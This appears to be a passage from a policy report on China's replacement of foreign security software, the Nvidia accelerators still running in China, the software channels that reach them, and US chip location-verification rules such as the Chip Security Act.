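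Bloomberg saw a copy of the directive. Lee (2026), in *China bans cybersecurity products from top US, Israeli firms*, writes that organizations had to identify any listed products they used and replace them with domestic ones in the first half of 2026, a much earlier deadline than the 2027 date reported for Document 79. The directive accused the vendors of links to intelligence agencies but gave no evidence and did not explain the security problems. Lee also describes a 19 December 2025 notice in which a securities regulator said recent work had found security issues in Palo Alto Networks products. If the order went out partly through industry regulators, some private AI developers may never have received it.

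The published lists contain 16 names, and the order mattered far more to some of them than to others.

| Company | Known presence in China | Reply to reporters in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VMware (owned by Broadcom) | Six Broadcom locations | None |
| Palo Alto Networks | Five offices, including one in Macau | None |
| Fortinet | Three mainland offices and one in Hong Kong | None |
| Check Point | Support addresses in Shanghai and Hong Kong | None |
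| CrowdStrike | No offices, staff or servers | Does not sell there; expects a negligible effect |
| SentinelOne | Similar to CrowdStrike | No direct revenue from China |
| Recorded Future, Claroty | No sales | Do not do business there |
| McAfee | Not stated | Makes products for consumers, not governments or large companies |
| Orca Security | Not stated | Had received no notice; called a ban a step in the wrong direction |
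| Mandiant, Wiz, Rapid7, CyberArk, Cato Networks, Imperva | Not stated | None |

At least four of the companies had no sales in China for the order to affect. The order could reduce foreign reach only for the vendors in the first four rows, and none of them explained what they would do about existing customers.

VMware stands out because security is a small part of its business. Its main product is a hypervisor, which divides a server into virtual machines, runs beneath their operating systems, and controls their memory and storage. A Chinese company could replace Red Hat with Kylin inside every virtual machine and still depend on American software underneath. But administrators normally decide when to install a new version, so VMware's updates are slower and easier to refuse than CrowdStrike's were in 2024.

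Withdrawal is the more realistic worry. Broadcom sells VMware's software by subscription, so a customer who stops paying generally loses access to new versions and most patches. Switching to another product is laborious because engineers have to move and test each virtual machine. Chinese suppliers such as Sangfor and Huawei sell alternatives, and China's large cloud companies generally build their own hypervisors from open-source code. AI training often runs without a hypervisor, so a typical developer probably depends on VMware more for its business systems than for its training cluster.

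### Signs of compliance

No official figures show how many companies met the deadline. The clearest evidence concerns Palo Alto Networks. On 6 August 2026, five weeks after the deadline, China's internet regulator opened a formal review of products that the company sells in the country. Xinhua's *China's cybersecurity regulator conducts review of Palo Alto Networks products* (2026) gives the aim as protecting critical information infrastructure. This suggests that replacement was incomplete, since the regulator would have little reason to review the products if no important organisations still used them. *China Opens Cybersecurity Review of Palo Alto Networks Products* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports the company as saying that the review did not affect its ability to support customers or deliver products in the region. The regulator does not appear to have announced a result.

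A day after the review opened, Gartner's *China's Review of Palo Alto Networks Signals Need for Cybersecurity Technology Review* (Chen, Zhao and Yu, 2026) advised security managers to make an inventory of their foreign technology. The January directive had already required companies to identify the listed products, so some of the paper's intended readers had apparently not finished that step or had never received the order.

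The pressure also affects vendors. In February, Insurance Journal (2026) carried a Reuters story that Palo Alto executives had softened a report linking a hacking campaign to China. Unnamed sources said the executives feared retaliation against staff in China or clients elsewhere. If that is right, Palo Alto's business in China gave Beijing some influence over the company, even as Beijing said it was worried about the company's access to China.

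### The cost of leaving a foreign vendor

Removing a foreign security product closes its update channel, but stopping updates before a replacement is ready can leave a company exposed to attack. Suppose an AI developer protects its cluster with a Fortinet firewall and orders a Chinese replacement in January that will not be ready until June. If it stops installing Fortinet's updates at once, it spends five months behind a firewall with known holes. If it keeps updating until the replacement works, Fortinet can still reach the cluster through updates during those months, but ordinary criminals have a harder time getting in. The second course looks safer for most companies, because attacks on unpatched firewalls are common and there is no public record of Fortinet sabotaging a customer.

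The American ban on Kaspersky forced a similar choice. The government had warned that Kaspersky might withhold updates from selected customers, and the ban stopped updates to all customers in the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security let the company supply updates until 29 September 2024, to give customers about three months to switch. People who kept using the software after that broke no law, but they took on the risk of running it without updates.

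AI has made gaps like this more dangerous. AI tools are finding flaws in existing software far faster than human researchers used to, and a published flaw shows attackers where to look. A product that misses six months of patches now has more known flaws than it would have had a few years ago. A Chinese vendor can use the same tools to check its code, but it still has to fix the flaws they find and get the fixes to its customers.

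Domestic replacements are plentiful. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Firms React to China's Reported Software Ban* puts the number of Chinese cybersecurity companies at more than 5,000. The quality of their products is harder to judge from outside. Vendors with customers in many countries see a wider range of attacks, and their products have been used longer in large foreign networks. But an AI developer in China may worry most about American intelligence agencies, and it could reasonably doubt that an American vendor would warn it about them. That developer might still be better off with a less-tested domestic product. The product would give a Chinese company the same deep access to the developer's machines, though, and SecurityWeek reports that all of the top 20 Chinese security firms work with the government.

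## Nvidia accelerators still running in China

A company can replace a firewall in a few months, but a training cluster is much harder to give up because its accelerators can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and engineers have spent years writing software for them. Most accelerators in China's older AI clusters came from Nvidia, which has now almost stopped selling them there. In November 2026, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company's forecasts included no more licensed sales to China of Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20), according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The chips already in China still work and still accept Nvidia's software.

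### How the chips got there

The oldest Nvidia accelerators still running in China are V100s and A100s that Chinese companies bought freely before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022. Nvidia then designed slower versions for China, the A800 and H800, and sold them until Washington tightened the rules a year later. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, a Hopper chip with much less computing power than the H800. In November 2025 it was still the most advanced AI chip Nvidia could legally sell to China, according to Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025).

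The H200 is far more powerful. President Trump agreed to its sale in late 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that the US had licensed a growing number of buyers. But Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that month that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. The Chinese government was holding back most of the deliveries.

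ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* says those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in its second quarter. Licensed Hopper sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the third quarter, and Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s there. If each chip sold for $25,000 to $30,000, which is a rough guess, $2.4 billion would buy between 80,000 and 96,000 H200s.

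Smugglers brought other Nvidia accelerators into China. Reuters found in late 2025 that H200s and the newer B200s were widely available there through unofficial dealers, although US rules barred both at the time. Nobody has a reliable count of the smuggled chips. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, but the criminal investigation is unfinished. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Some of the chips from those deals may have gone to China.

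Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, which export rules written for physical shipments did not prevent. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell, a newer Nvidia system that the United States does not allow into China. The article doesn't describe these signs. It cites an export lawyer who thinks the training may have taken place abroad. If so, rented chips would be important to China's best models even if smuggled ones are scarce.

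### Market shares and the installed base

Published figures on Nvidia's position in China differ widely, partly because they measure different things. *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (TechNode, 2026) reports shipment data from the research firm IDC. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a forecast from another research firm, TrendForce. The other two figures come from the chipmakers. Huawei (2026) published remarks by its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, and Reuters reported Nvidia's estimate.

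| Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia 34%, Huawei 28% | IDC, first half of 2026 | Number of data center accelerators shipped in China |
| Foreign suppliers 21%, domestic chip suppliers 56%, internet companies' own chips 23% | TrendForce forecast for all of 2026 | China's AI server market |
| Ascend ahead of Nvidia | Huawei, September 2026 | Market share on Huawei's own data, with no number, unit or period |
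| Nvidia 0%, down from 95% in 2022 | Nvidia, reported in November 2025 | Nvidia's own estimate of its share of the Chinese AI chip market |

The IDC count is the most useful of these because it covers a finished period and comes from neither chipmaker. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in the half-year, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and 572,000 from Huawei, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7% of shipments, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

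Even so, 678,000 is surprisingly large, given that Nvidia had put its own share at zero a few months before and hardly any H200s arrived during the period. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese report on the same data, points out that IDC did not say which products it had counted or whether they included the banned B200 and B300. The total might include servers that sellers already had in stock, weaker chips that need no licence, or smuggled ones. The missing breakdown matters less for measuring Nvidia's reach than for judging export controls, since all of these chips run Nvidia's software.

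Xu has a commercial interest in the answer and conceded that data on Nvidia's share in China is "pretty hard to collect". Still, the claim could be right for the months after June. Huawei's shipments had nearly doubled in a year while Nvidia's had nearly halved, so Huawei may well have been shipping more than Nvidia by September.

All these figures cover new sales. No one publishes a count of the chips in use, but the IDC data gives some idea. If Nvidia's 678,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 were 44% below the previous year's figure, it shipped about 1.2 million accelerators in the first half of 2025. Over those two half-years, Nvidia shipped about 1.9 million chips and Huawei roughly 900,000. These totals exclude the second half of 2025 and all the earlier years, when Nvidia's lead was larger. Huawei could therefore outsell Nvidia for several years before Chinese data centers had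 more Ascends than Nvidia chips.

Chip counts also give an aging V100 the same weight as a new H200, and they do not separate training from everyday use of finished models. Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) reported in July that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that shipments of accelerators other than GPUs, most of them Chinese, came to 1.016 million in the first half of 2026, just over half of the total. These accelerators cannot run unmodified CUDA programs, so developers who switch must also move their software. Xu expects the training version of Huawei's newest chip to be available in large numbers only from around the start of 2027, and says production capacity will decide how many developers can use it. Until then, Chinese developers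 have good reason to keep all their Nvidia chips.

### The November 2025 order

Beijing has tried to keep new Nvidia chips out of at least some data centers. Two unnamed sources told Reuters in November 2025 that regulators had issued guidance requiring new data center projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Under the guidance, projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips and cancel plans to buy more, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

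State funding is much more widespread than state ownership, so this order could bind private companies that Xinchuang does not cover. Reuters' review of government tenders found more than $100 billion in state funding for AI data centers since 2021, and most data centers in China have received some. One of the projects that stopped belonged to a private technology company that had planned to install Nvidia chips in a northwestern province.

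The sources did not know whether the order applied nationwide and did not identify the regulators behind it. *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025), from the American foreign policy institute FDD, calls the order a law that tells all state-funded data centers to stop using foreign chips, but acknowledges that it sets no guidelines for existing data centers. Reuters' narrower account seems more reliable, and it fits better with Beijing's later decision to let some H200s in.

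According to that account, the order does not require finished data centers to remove anything. It also does not cover facilities built without state money, chips that companies rent abroad, or American parts other than AI chips, such as host processors and network cards. A project that must remove its Nvidia chips can presumably sell them to a private company that faces no such restriction, where they would continue to receive Nvidia's updates.

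### How Nvidia's software gets to a chip

An Nvidia accelerator needs three kinds of software, and they travel by different routes.

Nvidia's driver lets the operating system use the chip. Anyone can download it from Nvidia's website without proving where the chip came from, and Linux distributors also repackage it. CUDA, which runs on top of the driver, includes libraries of ready-made code for the calculations that AI models need most. These libraries are also free, and many developers never get them from Nvidia directly, because the PyTorch installer usually fetches the matching versions from a public package repository. Chinese universities and cloud companies run mirrors of these repositories.

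Some of the firmware comes with the driver. On recent data center GPUs, the driver loads this firmware into a small management processor on the chip each time the driver starts. The rest is stored in permanent memory on the accelerator and on the circuit board that connects the accelerators in a server. Its updates usually come from the server maker or from Nvidia's support site, which generally requires a customer account.

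The chip checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware but does not check the CUDA libraries, which are ordinary files. An installer may verify them, but an engineer can later replace them or write alternatives, as DeepSeek did for some of its most demanding calculations.

None of this requires a live connection to Nvidia. The main exception is the software that divides one GPU among several virtual machines. It needs a valid licence, but the customer can run the licence server on its own premises.

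Age is a bigger problem for these accelerators than disconnection. In August 2025 Nvidia released CUDA 13, which no longer supports the V100. This had no immediate effect on Chinese owners of V100s, because CUDA 12 still runs. But AI software developers gradually stop testing new versions on old CUDA releases, and eventually a new model will not run on the old chips without extra work. Nvidia dropped support for the V100 worldwide for ordinary commercial reasons, but a deliberate withdrawal of support from China would probably have much the same effect at first.

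### Support for restricted and smuggled chips

Nvidia's public downloads don't depend on a chip's history, so a smuggled H100 can run the same driver as a legally sold one. But Nvidia has said that it services only authorized hardware, and US export rules generally forbid companies from servicing chips they know were exported illegally. The owner of a smuggled chip therefore can't get warranty coverage, replacement parts or engineering help from Nvidia.

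GPU faults can be disruptive in a large cluster. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted the job about 220 times in 54 days, or roughly once every six hours. Many such faults clear after a restart, but some chips need repair or replacement. Small workshops in Shenzhen repair banned Nvidia chips, and operators can take parts from broken servers. These methods can substitute for vendor support on a few thousand chips, but a developer would struggle to keep a very large cluster running that way.

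Smuggled chips have better prospects of continued software support than legal ones. Nvidia will keep writing software for the H100 and B200, which are smuggled into China, as long as its largest American customers keep using them. It sold the H800 and H20 legally, mainly to China, and could drop them from future drivers with little effect on customers elsewhere. But both chips share most of their design with the H100, so Chinese engineers would have a fair chance of adapting later software to them.

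Chips in Chinese-owned data centers abroad have an uncertain legal status. In guidance issued on 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips wherever they put them. Some data centers had already received chips without one. *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the guidance does not require them to stop using or servicing those chips "until further notice". Their access to support therefore depends on a decision that the US government could presumably reverse quickly by issuing a new notice.

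### A private cluster in China

A hypothetical private company in Hangzhou runs 3,000 H800s from 2023 and 1,000 H200s bought from an unofficial dealer. It took no state money, so the November 2025 order does not apply to it. As with any working Nvidia cluster, the obstacles to altering this one are delivering the change and avoiding detection.

How often updates reach the cluster depends on the kind of software. The engineers who run it update firmware cautiously and may leave it alone for a year if nothing is wrong. CUDA libraries are updated more often because researchers install new versions of PyTorch whenever a project needs them, usually from a Chinese mirror. Nvidia can therefore expect its newer library code to reach the cluster eventually, but it cannot choose when.

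Avoiding detection is again the harder part. Nvidia does not know that the 1,000 smuggled chips are in Hangzhou and cannot see who installs a file downloaded from a mirror, so it could not prepare a special version for this company. A change to the general release would also reach American laboratories. Few people outside China would notice a fault that affected only the H800, but security researchers around the world could still examine the files containing it.

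Nvidia could not easily disable the cluster either. The chips can run without contacting the company, and Nvidia denies that they contain a remote off switch. Chinese regulators raised the possibility of such a switch in the H20 in 2025.

Withdrawing support could do more, but cutting off downloads would achieve little by itself, because any customer elsewhere could pass on a working copy of a new driver. Nvidia's engineers and spare parts are harder to replace, but the cluster's owner already does without both for its smuggled chips. The strongest form of withdrawal the United States has is to stop sales of newer chips, which would leave the existing cluster running while its owner's competitors abroad move ahead.

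### A rented cluster in Southeast Asia

If the same company rents 4,000 Blackwell chips from an operator in Malaysia, it gives up most of its defences. The operator installs the drivers and firmware. It probably has a support contract with Nvidia and wants to keep its machines current, so updates arrive promptly and the chips accept them. The Chinese tenant can inspect the software it brings, but it generally cannot examine the firmware or hold back an update. All four conditions are easier to meet in Malaysia than in Hangzhou, although the operator and its other tenants might still notice a harmful change.

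An American official would not need an update to stop the work, because the operator can close the tenant's account and has a strong reason to do so if its own supply of chips is at risk. The tenant would lose the whole cluster at once. Regularly copying its partly trained model back to China would limit the damage, but the tenant would still need somewhere else to continue training.

*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes a rule that Washington issued on 16 November 2026 with immediate effect. The rule requires overseas data centers to identify their end users if they serve companies in China and certain other countries. It also requires additional licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson reports that companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days, until mid-February 2027,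 to obtain these licences. Technopolis News describes the rule more broadly, as barring advanced US chips from foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely.

Much of the rule's effect comes from its control over future sales. An operator that already owns 20,000 Nvidia chips will want the next generation too, and keeping a Chinese tenant can lose it the chance of a licence. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data center revenue next year, compared with $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in its last quarter. This suggests that overseas computing matters a great deal to Chinese developers. Some of the lost revenue would come from customers in the five countries with no ties to China, however, so the estimate overstates Chinese demand by an unknown amount.

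### The AI Overwatch Act and the case for selling

Members of Congress want to make the halt in sales harder for a president to reverse. The AI Overwatch Act, which Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, would let Congress review and block licences to export advanced AI chips to China, much as it can review foreign arms sales. Senators were still considering such proposals in mid-November 2026, according to Tang.

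The bill covers chip exports and would not cut off drivers for chips already in China. Over time it would still shrink Nvidia's reach, because fewer chips there would need its updates. If the H200 licences had led to 200,000 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, those chips would have run Nvidia's software into the 2030s. Supporters of the bill would accept that loss of reach, because the same chips would have trained Chinese models. For now the bill would change little, as Nvidia has stopped selling and Beijing was rejecting most H200s.

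Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that selling chips to China served America's interest because it kept China's AI industry dependent on American hardware. ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) quotes his view that the United States should protect its security and "simultaneously" compete for exports. His point about dependence is partly right. Reuters notes that Chinese developers used to Nvidia's software have been reluctant to switch to domestic alternatives, and a developer who leaves CUDA has less reason to come back.

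China's dependence on Nvidia provides less leverage than it might seem. A new chip gives a Chinese developer computing power immediately, while withdrawing support would take years to hurt, and publicly available drivers would be hard to withhold. The leverage also depends on China's willingness to stay dependent. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better hardware.

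## The H20 dispute and the US plan to verify where chips are

Beijing also has a security argument against relying on Nvidia. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company over claims that someone could track its H20 chips or switch them off remotely. Nvidia denied the claims. Members of the US Congress had already proposed a bill to verify where exported AI chips end up, and the regulator cited it as one reason for the summons. The proposal is now close to passing as part of the annual defense bill.

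### The summons

The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and lifted the block about two weeks before the summons. Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025).

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's short statement. In it, the regulator refers to "serious security issues" in Nvidia's chips and to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. It also says unnamed American AI experts revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were "already mature". The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20s it sold to China and to hand over supporting material. A backdoor is a hidden way to bypass a product's normal protections.

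The statement doesn't identify a particular vulnerability or describe any test of an H20. Its reference to experts may come from Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, published a few months earlier. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. Foster also proposed future rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. If the regulator relied on this report, it treated Foster's plan for remote shutdown as something Nvidia could already do.

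Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, was sceptical because the announcement gave so little detail, according to a press account quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025).

Nvidia replied on the day of the summons that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., then wrote a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. In December 2025 the company added that its GPUs contain no "hardware tracking technology". These statements are compatible with Foster's claim. A chip can hold a secret key that proves its identity, and that key would help someone build a tracking system even if the chip itself reports its location to nobody.

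A denial from the accused company is weak evidence by itself. The regulator's silence is stronger evidence, because Chinese laboratories have had plenty of H20s to examine and Beijing would have gained a lot by exposing a working off switch. Sixteen months later, the regulator does not appear to have published any such finding. The allegation remains unproven rather than refuted, since the laboratories could have missed a well-hidden function, or an agency that found one might have kept it secret.

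A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review would have been much worse. After the American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products, and other Chinese companies became wary of it. Nvidia lost business without a review. Officials pressed Chinese AI companies to avoid the H20, according to Windows Central.

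BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China* relays a 2025 Reuters report that American officials had hidden physical tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers. Buyers in China knew about this and searched the shipments for them. The devices are not evidence of a backdoor in the chips, but they would give Chinese buyers another reason to be suspicious.

### Nvidia's fleet software

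In December 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software for data centers, now called Fleet Intelligence. ForkLog's *Nvidia to Track Chips Amid Smuggling Allegations to China* (2025) relayed a Reuters report that Nvidia had built technology to verify its chips' location. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the technology could show which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling.

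The software became generally available in 2026. Customers install a small program, called an agent, on each GPU server. The agent collects readings such as temperature, power use, workload and hardware errors, as well as driver and firmware versions. It sends this data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and customers see the results on a dashboard. The service is free, and Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so customers can check what it collects.

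The service also offers attestation, a cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and runs unaltered firmware. The agent requests measurements of the GPU's current state. The GPU signs them using credentials stored on the device, which trace back to Nvidia, and the agent sends the result to Nvidia's verification service. The verification service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or fail. The check runs daily or when the customer requests it.

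Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H800, H20 and H200 are Hopper chips, so they can report their temperature through the service but cannot use it to prove their identity. The service does not cover the older A100s and V100s. Most of the Nvidia accelerators that Chinese companies bought legally are in one of these two groups.

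The agent cannot update or disable chips. It is read-only, so it can report a chip's settings but cannot change them or install new firmware. The chips also run without it, so if an operator removes the agent, Nvidia stops receiving data but the training job continues.

But Nvidia writes and revises the agent, so a later version could in principle do more. Nvidia would have to get customers to install that version and hide its purpose, which would be difficult because the source code is published. The data the agent collects is a more practical concern. The hypothetical H800 cluster in Hangzhou is hard to target partly because Nvidia doesn't know what software it runs. A customer who enrols in Fleet Intelligence gives up some of that protection.

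Until recently any customer could decline to enrol. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes the company's aim as combating "possible smuggling and diversion". *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia also created a post for a compliance chief, who will report to the board and to Jensen Huang. Huang had resigned as chief executive on 12 November but was back by the end of the month.

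Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, and it appears to rely on commercial pressure to enforce it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November that cloud providers in the region had to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. A company that refuses would still have working chips, but it could lose its partner status and perhaps its place in the queue for new chips. Fleet Intelligence can't disable anything, but Nvidia could use its data to decide which customers to stop supplying.

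### Locating a chip by signal delay

The service judges whether a chip is in an authorized place partly by how long signals take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In the usual design for such a check, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. The signature shows which chip answered, and because the number is new, nobody can have prepared the answer in advance.

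Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. The signal has to go out and come back, so the chip can be no farther away than half the distance that light covers in the measured time:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 0.8 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 × 0.8 ÷ 2 = 80 km of the server, in any direction. A very cautious inspector would widen this radius to 120 km to allow for radio links, since signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond.

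Errors in this measurement always make the chip look farther away. Busy networks, indirect cable routes and the chip's own processing time all lengthen the round trip. The owner of a smuggled chip could add more delay, but nobody can shorten the time that light needs to cover the distance. A fast reply therefore rules out distant locations, but a slow one might mean either that the chip is abroad or that it has a poor connection, so an inspector would have to follow it up in some other way.

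Suppose a server in Singapore checks chips in Johor, the neighbouring Malaysian state. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. If a slow network delayed the reply from a chip in Johor to 10 milliseconds, that time would still show that the chip was within 1,000 km. The check could therefore be quite inaccurate and still rule out Hong Kong and mainland China, which is what matters to export officials.

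Location checks would work less well near a border. CSET says they are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). If ByteDance or Tencent moved an H200 from a data center in northern Hong Kong to one across the border in Shenzhen, in mainland China, the change in signal delay might be too small to notice.

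The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret, because a computer near the server could use a stolen copy to answer in the chip's place. Fleet Intelligence does not offer attestation on Hopper chips such as the H200, so it presumably has weaker evidence of which one replied. A chip in a crate cannot reply, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank IAPS, notes that signal delay reveals little during shipping and storage. IAPS suggests using delay as the first test and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

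A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Blackwell chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would pass a location check because they are in Malaysia.

Cost is not much of an obstacle. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million, the price of a few dozen H200s, to set up and run for several years.

### The Chip Security Act

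Export officials have little idea where most chips go after sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security is so short of resources that policing smuggling has been almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Senator Tom Cotton and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to address this. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026.

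A more recent text is Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga offered to the House defense bill at the end of June. It would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data center chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The department could choose from:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be;
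- periodic statements from an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that it still has all its chips;
- location checks by signal delay through a trusted server;
- other methods that show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chips.

The law could therefore take effect without adding any software to a chip. The department could also set different rules for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud company in Ireland might only have to submit statements, while a little-known operator in Malaysia might have to run location checks.

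| Step in the June 2026 text | Deadline | If the bill becomes law on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days after enactment | Late July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days after enactment | Late September 2027 |
| Commerce issues a final rule and requires a mechanism | One year after enactment | End of 2027 |
| Commerce completes its first study of stronger mechanisms | Two years after enactment | End of 2028 |
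| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms on the basis of that study | Within two years of the study | End of 2030 at the latest |

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that these periods are too long. Rehman, who has no legal training, also points out that inspections are optional and only have to be "periodic", so a dishonest operator might know when to expect one and move chips beforehand. The criticism of inspections seems right, although the department could fix this by requiring surprise visits in its regulations.

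The June text is also weaker than the March version in one respect. The March version required the department to mandate reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires this only as far as is consistent with the department's own recommendations to Congress, so officials who wanted a mild rule could recommend one. They could also waive the requirements to protect American competitiveness if they gave Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

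The clause on kill switches is the most relevant to the Chinese regulator's complaint. It says nothing in the law directs the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. Another clause says the law does not order physical changes to hardware for location checks. These clauses limit what Congress orders the department to do but do not clearly forbid it from requiring a kill switch under other powers, so a Chinese buyer would probably find a flat prohibition more reassuring.

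The law would do little about the chips already in China, because it targets products that move through export channels and the owner of a smuggled cluster would not volunteer for a location check. It would mainly affect third countries, where smugglers obtain many of their chips.

The bill is one of three chip bills that congressional leaders plan to attach to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The others are the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. According to a news report posted in July by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), all three would go into the Senate's version. Beijing objected the same week, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

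On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December congressional leaders had not released the final text, so the deadlines and the kill-switch clause could still change. Faisal describes a Chip Security Act that requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that negotiators have kept the choice of mechanisms.

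### Can the industry do it?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's reaction in discussions of technical safeguards was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster added that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

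One politician's memory of private meetings, offered in support of a bill he co-sponsors, is weak evidence on its own, but other evidence supports his account. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says that working prototypes exist on H100s. Nvidia's announcement of 30 November is better evidence, because a company would be unlikely to require customers to use a tool for location checks if it thought they were infeasible.

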